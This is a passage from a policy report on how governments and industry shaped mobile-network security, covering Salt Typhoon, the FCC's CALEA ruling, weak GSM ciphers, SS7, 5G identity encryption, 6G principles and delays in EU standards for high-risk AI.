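In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into American internet providers. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of compromised companies in the hundreds. The hackers targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

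News reports in October 2024 suggested that the hackers had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. On 13 November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a more limited joint statement. They confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a "limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

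That last finding shows that the hackers obtained surveillance-related data, but not that they used a carrier's wiretap function to listen to anyone or to enter a network. It also doesn't show how much of the data identified people under surveillance. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers might have been looking for data from foreign intelligence wiretaps, but that officials by then suspected they wanted wider access to Americans' information. Officials still didn't know how many victims there were or whether the hackers had left.

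The hackers' known methods suggest that the wiretap duty was not the main cause. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. Carriers also keep call records for their own purposes, so much of the theft could have happened without CALEA. T-Mobile, which has the same legal duties, largely avoided a wide breach because its security team noticed the intrusion early. SC Media reports that the team ended it by cutting the cable of a compromised system in a data centre.

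The duty did give spies something extra to steal, the list of people the FBI is watching. Such a list is very valuable to a foreign spy service because it reveals which of its agents are in danger. The FBI's own systems can expose this kind of information too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and it later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the breach exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm.

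Athens is therefore much better evidence than Salt Typhoon that an access function can become an attacker's tool. Neither case tests exceptional access to end-to-end encrypted messages, because in both the operator could already read the communications. But end-to-end encryption would have protected the content of calls and messages from anyone inside the operator's network. In December 2024 CISA, a US government agency, advised people at high risk of surveillance to use it, although US police had long complained about it.

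A network with a wiretap function counts as compromised under the test used for the ciphers, because a state's interest made users' protection weaker than it could have been. The risk to users is also harder to predict than with a shortened key. Anyone can calculate how long a 40-bit search takes, but the risk from a wiretap function depends on how well each operator protects the network around it.

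### Who has to secure the network?

The FCC tried to turn that protection into a legal duty on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. A carrier would be unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and limiting each employee's access. Failing to fix known vulnerabilities would also appear to break the law. The FCC said these measures had to cover the whole company, because an attacker could reach the surveillance equipment through an ordinary office system. It also proposed rules requiring many communications companies to write and follow security plans.

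Three trade associations representing the carriers asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and under new leadership it did so on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one. The majority's main legal argument was that CALEA's security clause covers only interceptions effected within a carrier's "switching premises", not its entire network. The majority also held that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which require public comment, and that the ruling was too vague for carriers to know what to fix first.

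The majority's reading of the clause is plausible. Carriers must still prevent unauthorised activation of taps inside their exchanges, but CALEA, as the FCC interprets it, no longer requires them to secure everything around those exchanges. This is a practical problem because even a well-protected exchange is at risk if an attacker can reach it from a badly protected office network.

In place of the ruling, the majority relied on carriers' voluntary commitments to fix outdated equipment faster, tighten access controls and share more information. The FCC said this cooperative approach had "demonstrable benefits", but its evidence came largely from a letter in which the associations that wanted the ruling withdrawn said carriers had acted "where practical". Commissioner Anna Gomez wrote in her dissent that the intrusions would not have happened if voluntary cooperation were enough. The associations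 welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying it let companies respond quickly to complex threats.

A year later, Gallagher revealed that CISA had withheld a report it commissioned in 2022, which warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden said earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is uncertain, because one weakness in the report was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange instructions, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to break in. One of the officials said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance.

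Congress is considering another voluntary approach. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and government agencies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would have 18 months to write security practices for the industry. Carriers would not have to follow the practices, and companies could choose whether to be certified by independent assessors. Cruz argued that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. Even if the bill passed in December 2026, the practices might not be ready until mid-2028, almost four years after the intrusions became public.

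## How long did known weaknesses stay in use, and why?

The industry took about eight years to withdraw A5/2, the export cipher for GSM calls, after researchers first exposed its weakness. GEA-1, the weakened cipher for mobile data, was still in current phones ten years after researchers first publicly broke it. SS7, the signalling system that connects operators, has been publicly known to be insecure since 2014, and spies still use it to track people. Governments helped create the two weak ciphers, but companies caused most of the delay in removing them.

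### A5/2: from 1999 to 2007

In 1999, cryptographers who had studied A5/2 expected that an attacker could break it in real time, according to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm*, a 2010 blog post. The industry began to act only after August 2003, when Barkan, Biham and Keller presented a more serious attack. A GSM phone generates its key the same way for every cipher, so the weakness of A5/2 could also expose calls encrypted with the stronger A5/1, even in countries that had never used A5/2.

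In May 2004 the security group of the GSM Association, the operators' organisation that had drawn up the 1993 export policy, proposed removing A5/2 from all phones and networks by the end of 2005. The association's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) stated that most of the world's GSM operators used the cipher because of export controls. The group had considered technical countermeasures that would have kept A5/2, but thought they would take considerably longer than withdrawal. It assumed that operators could switch to A5/1 with "a minor software upgrade" and that manufacturers would have no difficulty.

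The proposal listed export permission for A5/1 as "completed", so by then governments were no longer stopping operators that still used A5/2 from getting the stronger cipher. Export rules may explain some of the delay before May 2004, but little of the delay afterwards.

3GPP's security group agreed to the plan the same month. In its *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004), the group asked other 3GPP groups to stop requiring A5/2 in phones built to Release 6 of the specifications. It left removing the cipher from networks to the GSM Association because it considered this "an operator issue".

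*Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a page from the open-source mobile software project Osmocom, quotes meeting reports that show how the plan fell behind schedule. In November 2004 the security group approved a change to the rules for phones. It did not know how this would affect operators that had only A5/2, because they took no part in the standards bodies. In July 2006, seven months after the original deadline, some manufacturers were reluctant to remove the cipher while operators still used it. The GSM Association was still trying to convince operators, "mainly from North America".

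That is surprising, because the United States and Canada had been full members of COCOM and the 1993 policy entitled their operators to use A5/1. The meeting reports do not give the operators' reasons. Most likely they did not want to pay for an upgrade, but nobody has documented this.

In July 2007 the security group finally approved changes that banned A5/2 from phones. The GSM Association reported "very good progress" in moving operators to A5/1 and closed its project. Osmocom treats this as the end of A5/2's withdrawal, though the phrase "very good progress" suggests that a few networks had not yet switched.

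The industry was even slower to adopt A5/3, a stronger cipher that 3GPP published in May 2002. Phones and networks were supposed to support it by October 2004. In May 2007 the GSM Association's security group wrote that it was "gravely concerned" to find "virtually no support" for A5/3, although 3GPP had made it compulsory in Release 6 phones. A live test in Switzerland, with ten phones from seven manufacturers, succeeded only in 2009. That year the industry also discussed requiring network equipment to accept new ciphers through software alone, without replacing hardware.

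### GEA-1: a ban that nobody tested

In 2011 the researchers Nohl and Melette broke GEA-1 on stage in less than 15 minutes, though they did not publish the details. ETSI banned the cipher from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues later found that all six phones they tested still supported GEA-1. The phones were released between 2016 and 2018, included models from Apple, Samsung and Huawei, and used radio chips from five manufacturers.

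One of the researchers, David Rupprecht, concluded that manufacturers were "not following the standard properly" (Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021)). They had little reason to notice the mistake, because the Global Certification Forum, the industry's certification scheme for phones, added tests for the absence of GEA-1 only after the researchers reported the problem. Those tests became available in January 2021, more than seven years after the ban. For A5/2, the GSM Association had backed a similar test in 2006, before the ban took effect. That test probably helped A5/2 disappear faster, although the association also spent three years pressing companies to remove it.

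There is no sign that any government wanted GEA-1 to stay in phones after 2013. Operators did not need it either. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators worldwide in which none preferred GEA-1, 4 preferred its successor GEA-2, 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3, and 38 preferred no encryption. The researchers considered the remaining danger small, because most data now travels over 4G with another layer of encryption. After their report, ETSI also decided to remove GEA-2, which phones were still required to support.

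### SS7: a network built on trust

When someone texts a customer who is abroad, the two operators exchange instructions about where to deliver the message. In 2G and 3G networks, those instructions travel over SS7. According to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, SS7's designers assumed that everyone on the system would be a trustworthy operator. SS7 therefore has no built-in way to check who sent an instruction or whether someone has altered it, and it does not encrypt the contents.

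More than a thousand operators now use the system, and many other companies have paid for access. Someone with access can find a phone's approximate location, divert its calls and texts, or disrupt a network. 4G and 5G customers are exposed too, because their phones often also register on an older network in case they lose coverage.

The industry knew before the public did that SS7 needed protection. In February 2008 the GSM Association told 3GPP's security group that another of its committees would soon discuss two possible protections, "if they choose to do something". In August 2014 press reports described the tracking of phones through SS7.

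American regulators responded with advice. As the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024) recounts, an advisory committee began studying the problem in 2016 and recommended firewalls, monitoring and filtering in March 2017. The FCC encouraged carriers to adopt these measures and asked about their progress in 2018 and 2020. The large carriers replied that they had adopted the recommendations, and in July 2020 the FCC's chairman announced progress. In February 2024 Senator Ron Wyden called for mandatory minimum standards. The FCC asked about progress again in March, and also asked whether anyone had used the flaws to track Americans since 2018.

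The 2022 report that CISA withheld from the public had gone to federal agencies and members of Congress. EPIC, an American privacy group, requested a copy in 2024, sued in 2025 and released a redacted version in November 2026. EPIC says the report proves the government has known since at least 2022 that attackers were exploiting SS7.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, went further and banned operators from leasing out "Global Titles", the phone numbers that serve as addresses on the SS7 network. A leased number lets another company send instructions that appear to come from an established British operator. Ofcom found that British numbers had become one of the most significant and persistent sources of malicious SS7 traffic worldwide, and that the industry's own code of conduct and technical controls had not stopped it. The ban applied to new leases from 22 April 2025. Existing leases had a year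 to end, or until October 2026 for two kinds of service that were hard to move.

The ban makes it harder to get access to SS7 through British numbers, but it does not fix SS7 itself. The trade site Commsrisk complained that no other country had copied the British restrictions and that the industry's code still had no meaningful signatories two years after publication.

In *Bad Connection*, a report for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Miller and Lange (2026) traced two recent campaigns to track people through mobile networks, one of which targeted a well-known company executive in November 2024. They thought a commercial surveillance company was probably working for a state, but could not name the customers. They wrote that such tracking continues "unabated and without consequence".

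Some governments therefore have a motive to leave SS7 as it is, because they benefit from the weakness that others are trying to contain. But no public document shows a government blocking a repair. The commercial explanation has better support. SS7's successor Diameter, the protocol for 4G and most 5G roaming, supports encryption and checks on a sender's identity, but Miller and Lange report that operators have largely failed to use these protections.

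### The delays compared

| Weakness | Shown publicly | Change to the rules | Latest evidence | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/2 | 1999; stronger attack in August 2003 | Banned from phones in July 2007 | Most networks had changed by July 2007 | 8 years, or 4 from the second attack |
| A5/1 | Practical attack around 2010 | Replacement published in May 2002 | In use in Germany in March 2025 | about 15 years |
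| GEA-1 | 2011 | Banned from phones in 2013 | In current phones in June 2021 | 10 years |
| SS7 | August 2014 | US advice in March 2017; UK leasing ban in April 2025 | Tracking still going on in April 2026 | nearly 12 years |
| TEA1 | July 2023 | Replacement announced in October 2022 | ETSI still maintaining it in July 2025 | 2 years |

The figure for TEA1, the weakened police and industrial radio cipher, is short only because its weakness stayed secret for so long. ETSI changed the standard for GEA-1 within about two years, but the phones took much longer to change. A better cipher than A5/1 existed years before the practical attack on A5/1, so the delay was entirely in deploying it.

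The best recent evidence on A5/1 comes from Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues (2025), in *A5/1 is in the Air*. They placed inexpensive radio receivers at ten locations around Bonn between December 2024 and March 2025, and recorded 565,115 messages from 2G base stations that set which cipher a phone would use. On average across the locations, A5/1 accounted for about 16% of the messages at one of Germany's three largest operators, 54% at another and 3% at the third. The rest specified A5/3 or the newer A5/4.

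These figures cover one area and count connections, so a few old devices that connect often can raise an operator's share. The method also cannot detect unencrypted connections. But the gap between 3% and 54% in the same area suggests that an operator's choices or equipment matter, as well as the age of its customers' phones. An earlier Estonian study, described by Koch and colleagues, found that two of three operators used only A5/1. None used A5/2, so its withdrawal seems to have lasted.

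### Why repairs took so long

An operator that upgrades its network pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to customers, who can rarely tell which cipher protects a call. A5/2 was a partial exception. The GSM Association warned that the 2003 attack let outsiders listen to calls and also exposed operators to fraud and undermined their billing. That threat to revenue may be why A5/2 was the only weakness in the table that the industry removed within four years of a serious attack. With SS7, an operator could even profit from the weakness by leasing out its numbers, while the people tracked were often customers of foreign networks.

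Compatibility also slows repairs, because phones and networks have to change together. Manufacturers kept A5/2 in phones because some operators used it, and in early 2007 the GSM Association concluded that it first had to convince the operators to stop using it. Manufacturers also had little reason to add a new cipher, A5/3, to phones when hardly any network equipment supported it.

Many protections are also optional. Operators may run 2G data services without encryption and Diameter without its security features. But mandatory rules didn't solve the problem either. Release 6 phones had to support A5/3, and phones after 2013 were not allowed to support GEA-1, but manufacturers ignored both rules for years. A requirement had little effect unless someone tested for it or refused to approve products that failed.

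The standards bodies could not force anyone to comply. 3GPP could change its specifications but had no authority over networks already running. The GSM Association could only persuade its members, and in 2009 it was still trying to withdraw COMP128-1, an algorithm for checking customers' identities that researchers had broken about 12 years earlier. Regulators have more power, but it is limited. Ofcom could ban leasing only because it administers British phone numbers, so its ban does not cover operators using other countries' numbers.

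By the test for a compromised standard, commercial interests probably compromised the protection of GSM calls between 2004 and 2007, when some operators chose not to replace A5/2 although they could have. GEA-1 seems more likely to have survived through neglect. SS7 was designed for a smaller industry whose members trusted each other more, so its original weakness does not count as a compromise, but the failure to use the protections available in its successor may count as one.

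### Would faster withdrawal have cut people off?

The industry's main defence is that it cannot simply switch off old technology that people and machines depend on. This is true of SS7. British operators plan to close their 2G and 3G networks by 2033, but Ofcom expects them to need SS7 after that so their customers can use their phones in countries with older networks. Firewalls cannot block every dangerous message, because some attacks use the same instructions as ordinary services. Ofcom also accepted evidence that companies needed time to stop using leased numbers, and extended the general deadline from nine months to twelve.

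The defence is partly right for A5/1. Smart meters and vehicle trackers still rely on 2G, and some may not support anything newer. An operator that dropped A5/1 would have to refuse these devices or let them connect without encryption. At the German operator with the lowest share of A5/1 connections, those connections stayed at a steady level day and night, which suggests they came from machines rather than people. But they made up only 3% of that operator's connections, so an operator can keep A5/1 for old devices without using it for half its traffic.

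The defence is weak for the other two ciphers. In the survey no operator preferred GEA-1, so removing it from phones would have disconnected few people, if any. Phones without A5/2 would still have connected to networks that had not upgraded, but without encryption, as the earliest GSM phones already did there. In 2006 the GSM Association argued that this was preferable, because A5/2 by then gave no more protection than no encryption. Some in the industry worried that an on-screen warning about unencrypted calls would alarm customers, but the association pointed out that operators could turn the warning off.

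## Why did later mobile generations become more secure despite police objections?

3G and its successors protect the radio link much better than GSM did. 3G had a published cipher with a 128-bit key, and 5G can hide a subscriber's permanent identity from anyone listening nearby, although European police wanted to keep access to that identity. Many of the companies and governments involved in these later standards had also helped produce or prolong GSM's weak ciphers, so outside interests do not always weaken a standard.

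### What 3G changed

The designers of 3G started from a list of GSM's faults. ETSI's *3G Security; Security Principles and Objectives* (2000), which 3GPP approved in March 1999, lists nine weaknesses to correct. For example, attackers could impersonate a base station, and operators sent cipher keys unencrypted within and between their networks. GSM's encryption stopped at the base station, so calls crossed the microwave links behind it unencrypted. GSM also lacked the flexibility to improve its security over time.

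Vodafone researcher Michael Walker's *On the Security of 3GPP Networks* (2000) attributes GSM's security weaknesses more to deliberate restrictions on its design than to its basic mechanisms. GSM only had to be as secure as a fixed phone line, and its designers took this to mean that any part built with fixed-line technology needed no encryption. Walker wrote that the political climate had also ruled out publishing the design criteria for GSM's ciphers.

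3G let the phone check the network. In GSM, the network sends the phone a random number as a challenge. The SIM card combines it with a secret key shared with the customer's operator to compute an answer that proves who the customer is, but the phone can't tell who sent the challenge. In 3G, the challenge comes with a code that only someone with the shared key could have computed, and a counter that lets the SIM card reject a challenge that an attacker has recorded and sent again. 3G also lets the phone and the network detect altered instructions, and it extends encryption beyond the base station to a controller deeper in the network.

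SAGE designed the new cipher, KASUMI, in three months from August 1999. It based KASUMI on MISTY, a Japanese cipher that had already undergone some evaluation. Three groups of independent cryptographers, in Leuven, Paris and London, then had a month to look for flaws. According to 3GPP's *General Report on the Design, Specification and Evaluation* (2001), evaluation took 230 of the 550 working days that 3GPP paid for, compared with about 150 of 429 for GEA-1. Ericsson, Motorola and Nokia spent another 83 days on it at their own expense.

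This was still much less scrutiny than AES received, but 3GPP published the cipher and a report on its evaluation, so others could continue evaluating it. In 2010 three cryptographers published an attack on KASUMI that requires the attacker to obtain data encrypted under several keys related in a particular way. 3G does not normally create those conditions. In 2022 Preuß Mattsson wrote that all of 3GPP's weak algorithms dated from 2G.

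Publication then extended to GSM's own ciphers. SAGE had kept its detailed evaluation of A5/2 secret, but in 2002 3GPP agreed to the publication of all the documents on A5/3, including the design and evaluation report.

3G kept GSM's core network and signalling system to save money and let calls pass between old and new networks, so 3G customers could still be tracked through SS7.

### Looser export rules and fear of fraud

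Export controls, including the Wassenaar countries' 56-bit limit, still applied while SAGE was designing KASUMI. 3GPP wanted encryption stronger than GSM's, but it also wanted at least one cipher that companies could export worldwide.

3GPP dealt with the conflict by allowing a shorter key. If the effective key length had to be less than 128 bits, the remaining bits would be zeros, as the last ten bits of the A5/1 key had been, but this time anyone could read about the option in the requirements. According to the requirements reproduced in iTecSpec's *General algorithm requirements*, 3GPP also intended phones to be free of export restrictions so that they could circulate worldwide, but expected stricter rules for network equipment.

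Export rules then loosened. In January 2000 the United States relaxed its controls on products sold to the general public with encryption keys of up to 64 bits. In 2002 its export control agency, BIS, also relaxed controls on such products with longer keys, after a change to the Wassenaar rules. Governments still kept some control. 3GPP records that ETSI supplied the KASUMI specification under a French export licence, even though anyone could download it.

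Looser export rules helped phones more than police radios. ETSI still cited export rules as its reason for limiting TEA7, its 2022 radio cipher, to 56 bits. The exemption for mass-market products may explain part of the difference, since specialised radios are not consumer goods.

Companies also had a financial reason to improve security. Researchers had recently used a flaw in GSM to clone phones, in 1998, and ETSI's list of GSM's faults included "opportunities for fraud" on networks that did not use encryption. The designers expected people to shop with 3G phones, so fraud could cause larger losses. 3GPP also thought that publishing its algorithms would help it compete. A rival American standards group was asking for proposals with open algorithms, according to 3GPP's *3G Security; Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999).

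ETSI also complained in its list that GSM's designers had treated lawful interception as an afterthought. 3GPP therefore planned better wiretapping functions alongside better encryption. The two were compatible because governments could accept strong encryption on the radio link and still get the content of calls from operators on their territory.

Walker's account supports the political explanation, but he was the official responsible for the KASUMI specification at 3GPP for years and had reason to present the new process favourably. The committee papers do not show whether fraud or freer exports mattered more. But without looser export rules, 3GPP would probably have had to use the shorter key for at least some countries.

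### ZUC: a cipher for the Chinese market

4G already had two sound 128-bit ciphers, one based on AES, when 3GPP added a third in 2011. This was ZUC, which Chinese researchers had designed. Manufacturers expected China to require domestic encryption, and including ZUC in the international standard let them sell there without building a separate system.

ZUC shows that a state can get its preferred cipher into a standard without making anyone less safe. SAGE and outside cryptographers examined the cipher, and its designers fixed a flaw that outsiders had found in an early version. Operators in other countries could use the two existing ciphers instead. The main drawback was that manufacturers had another algorithm to build and test. In December 2012, after American complaints, China agreed not to require any particular encryption standard for commercial 4G equipment. ZUC stayed in the specifications,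 and 5G uses it too.

### How 5G hides a subscriber's identity

Each SIM card has a permanent number, the IMSI, that identifies the subscriber. Networks normally use temporary numbers in its place, but in 2G, 3G and 4G a phone sometimes has to send the IMSI unencrypted, before it and the network have agreed on a key. A device called an IMSI catcher exploits this by imitating a base station and collecting the IMSIs of phones that try to connect.

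A 5G phone can encrypt the part of this number that identifies the subscriber, using a public key belonging to the subscriber's own operator. Only that operator can decrypt it. The encrypted version changes each time, so an eavesdropper can't use it to recognise the same person later. The country and operator codes stay readable because a foreign network needs them to contact the right operator. Preuß Mattsson warned that this can still expose people who are roaming. For example, a foreign operator's only customer in a small town would be easy to follow.

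#### What the police feared

Police use IMSI catchers to locate phones and to find out which SIM card a suspect is using. In an April 2019 paper quoted by Statewatch, Europol called them "indispensable" for lawful surveillance of people who often change SIM cards. The campaign group Privacy International objects that they are indiscriminate, because they can identify everyone at a demonstration or a football match. Criminals and foreign spies can also use them.

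The following month Gilles de Kerchove, the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, sent governments a restricted paper, the Council of the European Union's *Law enforcement and judicial aspects related to 5G* (2019). He warned that encrypting the IMSI would stop police from identifying and locating suspects' devices, and that 5G's ability to detect false base stations would reveal police IMSI catchers. He also feared that 3GPP might make end-to-end encryption compulsory, which would hide the content of calls even from operators.

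He also worried about the layout of 5G networks. Several companies can run separate virtual networks on the same equipment, and data can travel between nearby users without passing through a central point. Police might then need help from many companies, some abroad, and might find that no single company had a complete copy of a suspect's communications.

The warning about the IMSI was partly exaggerated. The customer's operator can decrypt the number, and it gives the number to whichever network the phone is using after authenticating the customer. Police who already know their target can still take an order to an operator. They can no longer collect numbers over the air without an operator's help, which matters most when they don't know which SIM card a suspect has just bought.

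#### What they asked for

De Kerchove wrote that it "may not be too late to influence standard definition". He wanted the EU to put more pressure on industry and standards bodies, and he suggested that Europol consider joining ETSI. He also wanted more police in SA3-LI, the 3GPP subgroup for interception.

Because he thought companies dominated 3GPP, he also proposed national laws. These would require providers to supply a complete, decrypted copy of a target's communications, keep location data available at all times, and help keep IMSI catchers working. A 2018 EU law already let national regulators require interception capability as a condition of approving 5G services.

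The demand about IMSI catchers was the hardest to reconcile with security. A phone that gives its permanent number to a false base station run by the police will also give it to one run by a criminal, because it can't distinguish the two. De Kerchove asked in his paper whether any technology could allow interception and also provide the highest protection against attackers, but he did not offer one.

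#### What 3GPP did

3GPP kept identity encryption, which was already in Release 15, the first set of 5G specifications. It finished the main parts of that release in 2018. Australian authorities warned publicly about 5G in February 2018, but interception experts from 16 EU countries did not hold their first larger meeting on it until February 2019. De Kerchove acknowledged that some specifications were already frozen.

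EU interior ministers discussed his concerns on 7 June 2019 (Wahl, 2019, *EU CTC*). Lawful interception then appeared in a new draft of the EU's conclusions on 5G (Agence Europe, *Lawful interception of communications appears in Finnish draft conclusions on 5G*). Neither the discussion nor the draft changed the protection already in the standard.

The police did get much of what they wanted elsewhere. Release 16, which 3GPP completed in 2020, did not make end-to-end encryption compulsory, though this may not have been a response to the police papers. Alf Zugenmaier, a vice-chairman of 3GPP's security group, said in 2019 that members had settled the matter behind the scenes long before, and that 5G would encrypt each stage of the route separately so that authorities could get access at points inside the network. SA3-LI also specified interception functions for the new core network.

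Police were still worried after the standard was complete. In the Council of the European Union's *Lawful Interception* (2020), the German presidency wrote that 5G would "significantly impair" interception. The presidency supported a permanent group of national interception chiefs at Europol, partly so that they could contribute to standards.

### What limits the protection

Operators can leave identity encryption off. Preuß Mattsson expected wide use in large parts of the world, but wrote that making such protection optional was no longer considered best practice and advised customers to check with their operator. Many early 5G networks also used a 4G core, which doesn't support the feature, so a phone could show a 5G symbol and still expose its IMSI.

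Older networks leave another gap. 5G makes it hard to redirect a connected phone to 2G, but an attacker can jam the 5G signal so that the phone falls back to 2G, or a phone may connect to a false 2G base station first. The phone then has only 2G's protections. Google added a setting to Android 12 that lets users turn 2G off, but this helps only people who know about it and can manage without 2G coverage.

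Identity encryption also does not prevent interception inside the network, or tracking of a known phone number through SS7 if the customer's operator still relies on older networks.

An optional feature fails the robustness test, but this one gives operators a strong protection they did not have before. There is no public evidence that police pressure made the feature optional, and operators' usual wish for flexibility could explain the choice.

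### Which conditions helped security win?

| Proposal | Government interests | Commercial interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit cipher in 3G | Export rules were loosening | Less fraud, more trust, worldwide sales | 3GPP adopted and published it |
| ZUC in 4G | China wanted a domestic cipher | Access to the Chinese market | 3GPP added it as a third option |
| Identity encryption in 5G | Police objected late; other officials wanted secure networks | A more secure product to sell | Equipment must support it, but operators may leave it off |
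| Forward secrecy in 5G's main identity check | No public government position | Companies disagreed | The proposal failed |

Most importantly, opponents of strong security lost their veto. SAGE could not release A5/2 without national authorities' approval, because manufacturers needed export licences. In 2019 the police had no comparable control over identity encryption. They could lobby, vote in a committee where companies outnumbered them, or ask for new laws, all of which took time.

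Governments also disagreed among themselves. In March 2019 EU leaders had backed a joint effort to secure 5G networks, and the Commission had started assessing the risks. In his paper, De Kerchove welcomed the strong market position of Ericsson and Nokia. A government that intervened for the police would have weakened a product it wanted to be secure and wanted European companies to sell. West Germany had also wanted strong encryption in the 1980s, but the governments that opposed strong encryption then had export controls to support their position.

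Commercial demand helped most when weak security cost the companies money. They were losing money to fraud, so they had reason to build better identity checks into 3G. For 5G, manufacturers hoped to sell to carmakers, hospitals and factories, and the German presidency accepted that such uses required tamper-proof communications. Operators gained less directly from hiding a customer's identity, which may be why they kept the option not to.

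Public documents made faults in ciphers easier to find and correct, and made objections visible, as with forward secrecy. But openness alone cannot explain the 5G outcome, since identity encryption and forward secrecy went through the same committee.

Embarrassment over earlier flaws also had mixed results, because it could draw attention to a problem but 3GPP's members still had to agree on a fix. It helped persuade 3GPP to publish its ciphers after outsiders had exposed GSM's. In 2015 journalists reported, based on documents leaked by Snowden, that British and American spies had stolen SIM card keys from the manufacturer Gemalto. Gemalto denied that the theft was massive, while Preuß Mattsson thought it might have affected billions of keys. Forward secrecy would have limited the damage from such a theft, but the proposal to add it to 5G's main identity check failed.

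### Security principles for 6G

Governments are trying to influence 6G much earlier. On 3 March 2026, while 3GPP was still drafting the main 6G requirements, the seven members of the Global Coalition on Telecoms (Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *GCOT Security and Resilience Principles for 6G*. The principles are voluntary, and their supporters include Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and AT&T, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Coalition of Western Countries Launches 6G Cybersecurity Guidelines*.

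Several of the principles address faults that survived in earlier generations. The governments want 6G to protect the privacy of user data by design and to be separate enough from older networks that their weaknesses do not determine its security. Network components should have to prove their identity before accessing data, which would make it harder for an intruder to move from one part of the network to another. 6G should also support quantum-safe encryption "from day one" if the necessary internet standards are ready. The coalition cites NIST's eight years of work on its first post-quantum standards as an example of proper scrutiny.

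The coalition also wants to keep phones from automatically connecting to false base stations when a disaster forces the phones onto another network. In 2019, De Kerchove wanted laws to keep the police's own false base stations working.

But the principles do not resolve the old conflict. Operators must be able to comply with national regulations, and connections with other networks must meet local rules for roaming customers. These clauses are broad enough to include lawful interception, though the text does not mention it. The text also does not mention forward secrecy or say whether operators may turn off identity encryption.

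In July 2026, a larger group of 25 governments, including France and Germany, made a more general commitment. In the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), published by NTIA, the US government's telecom policy agency, they agreed to explore working with industry to promote "strong global security standards" while supporting "market-driven standards development". They plan to review progress in person in 2027.

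## Will AI standards arrive in time?

3GPP's members can argue about 6G security before anyone sells a 6G phone, but AI standards have to cover products already in use. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The first one with legal effect arrived about 41 months later, in October 2026. By then the EU had postponed the duties the standards are supposed to explain.

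### How Europe fell behind

JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, started work on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission. The formal request for standards followed two years later and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. Parliament and the member states were then still negotiating the AI Act, which the EU did not publish until July 2024, so the committee spent more than a year writing technical detail for a law that could still change.

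CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the service has since updated.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found faults in their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The officials used a checklist that requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Those conditions are fairly easy to meet in a standard for an electrical plug, but a reproducible test for whether a hiring system is biased is much harder to write.

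The committee's own forecasts were too optimistic. In April, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (ETUC, 2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for people following JTC 21, warned of delays but still forecast that drafts would enter public consultation one after another that summer. The first draft, on quality management, entered consultation on 30 October.

The Commission was late as well. It missed a second deadline when it failed to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law.

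### The fast track, and the objection to it

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the formal vote, normally the last stage, if the result of the public enquiry was positive.

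Several members of JTC 21 warned that fast-tracking drafts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects the committee had found hardest to agree on. Critics feared that a smaller group would reach agreement by excluding people from the discussion.

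CEN-CENELEC replied in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the drafting group would consist of experts already active in the committee. The working groups would still see each draft "for information and final comments", and every national member and stakeholder could still comment during the enquiry. The measures were temporary, and CEN-CENELEC said it had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

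This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about influence. When the committee skips the formal vote, it will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Someone could point out a real fault during the enquiry, and the standard could still be published with that fault. If the Commission then cited that text, the faulty version would give a presumption of conformity. The main protection against this is the Commission's own review, which its *General FAQ* describes as substantive.

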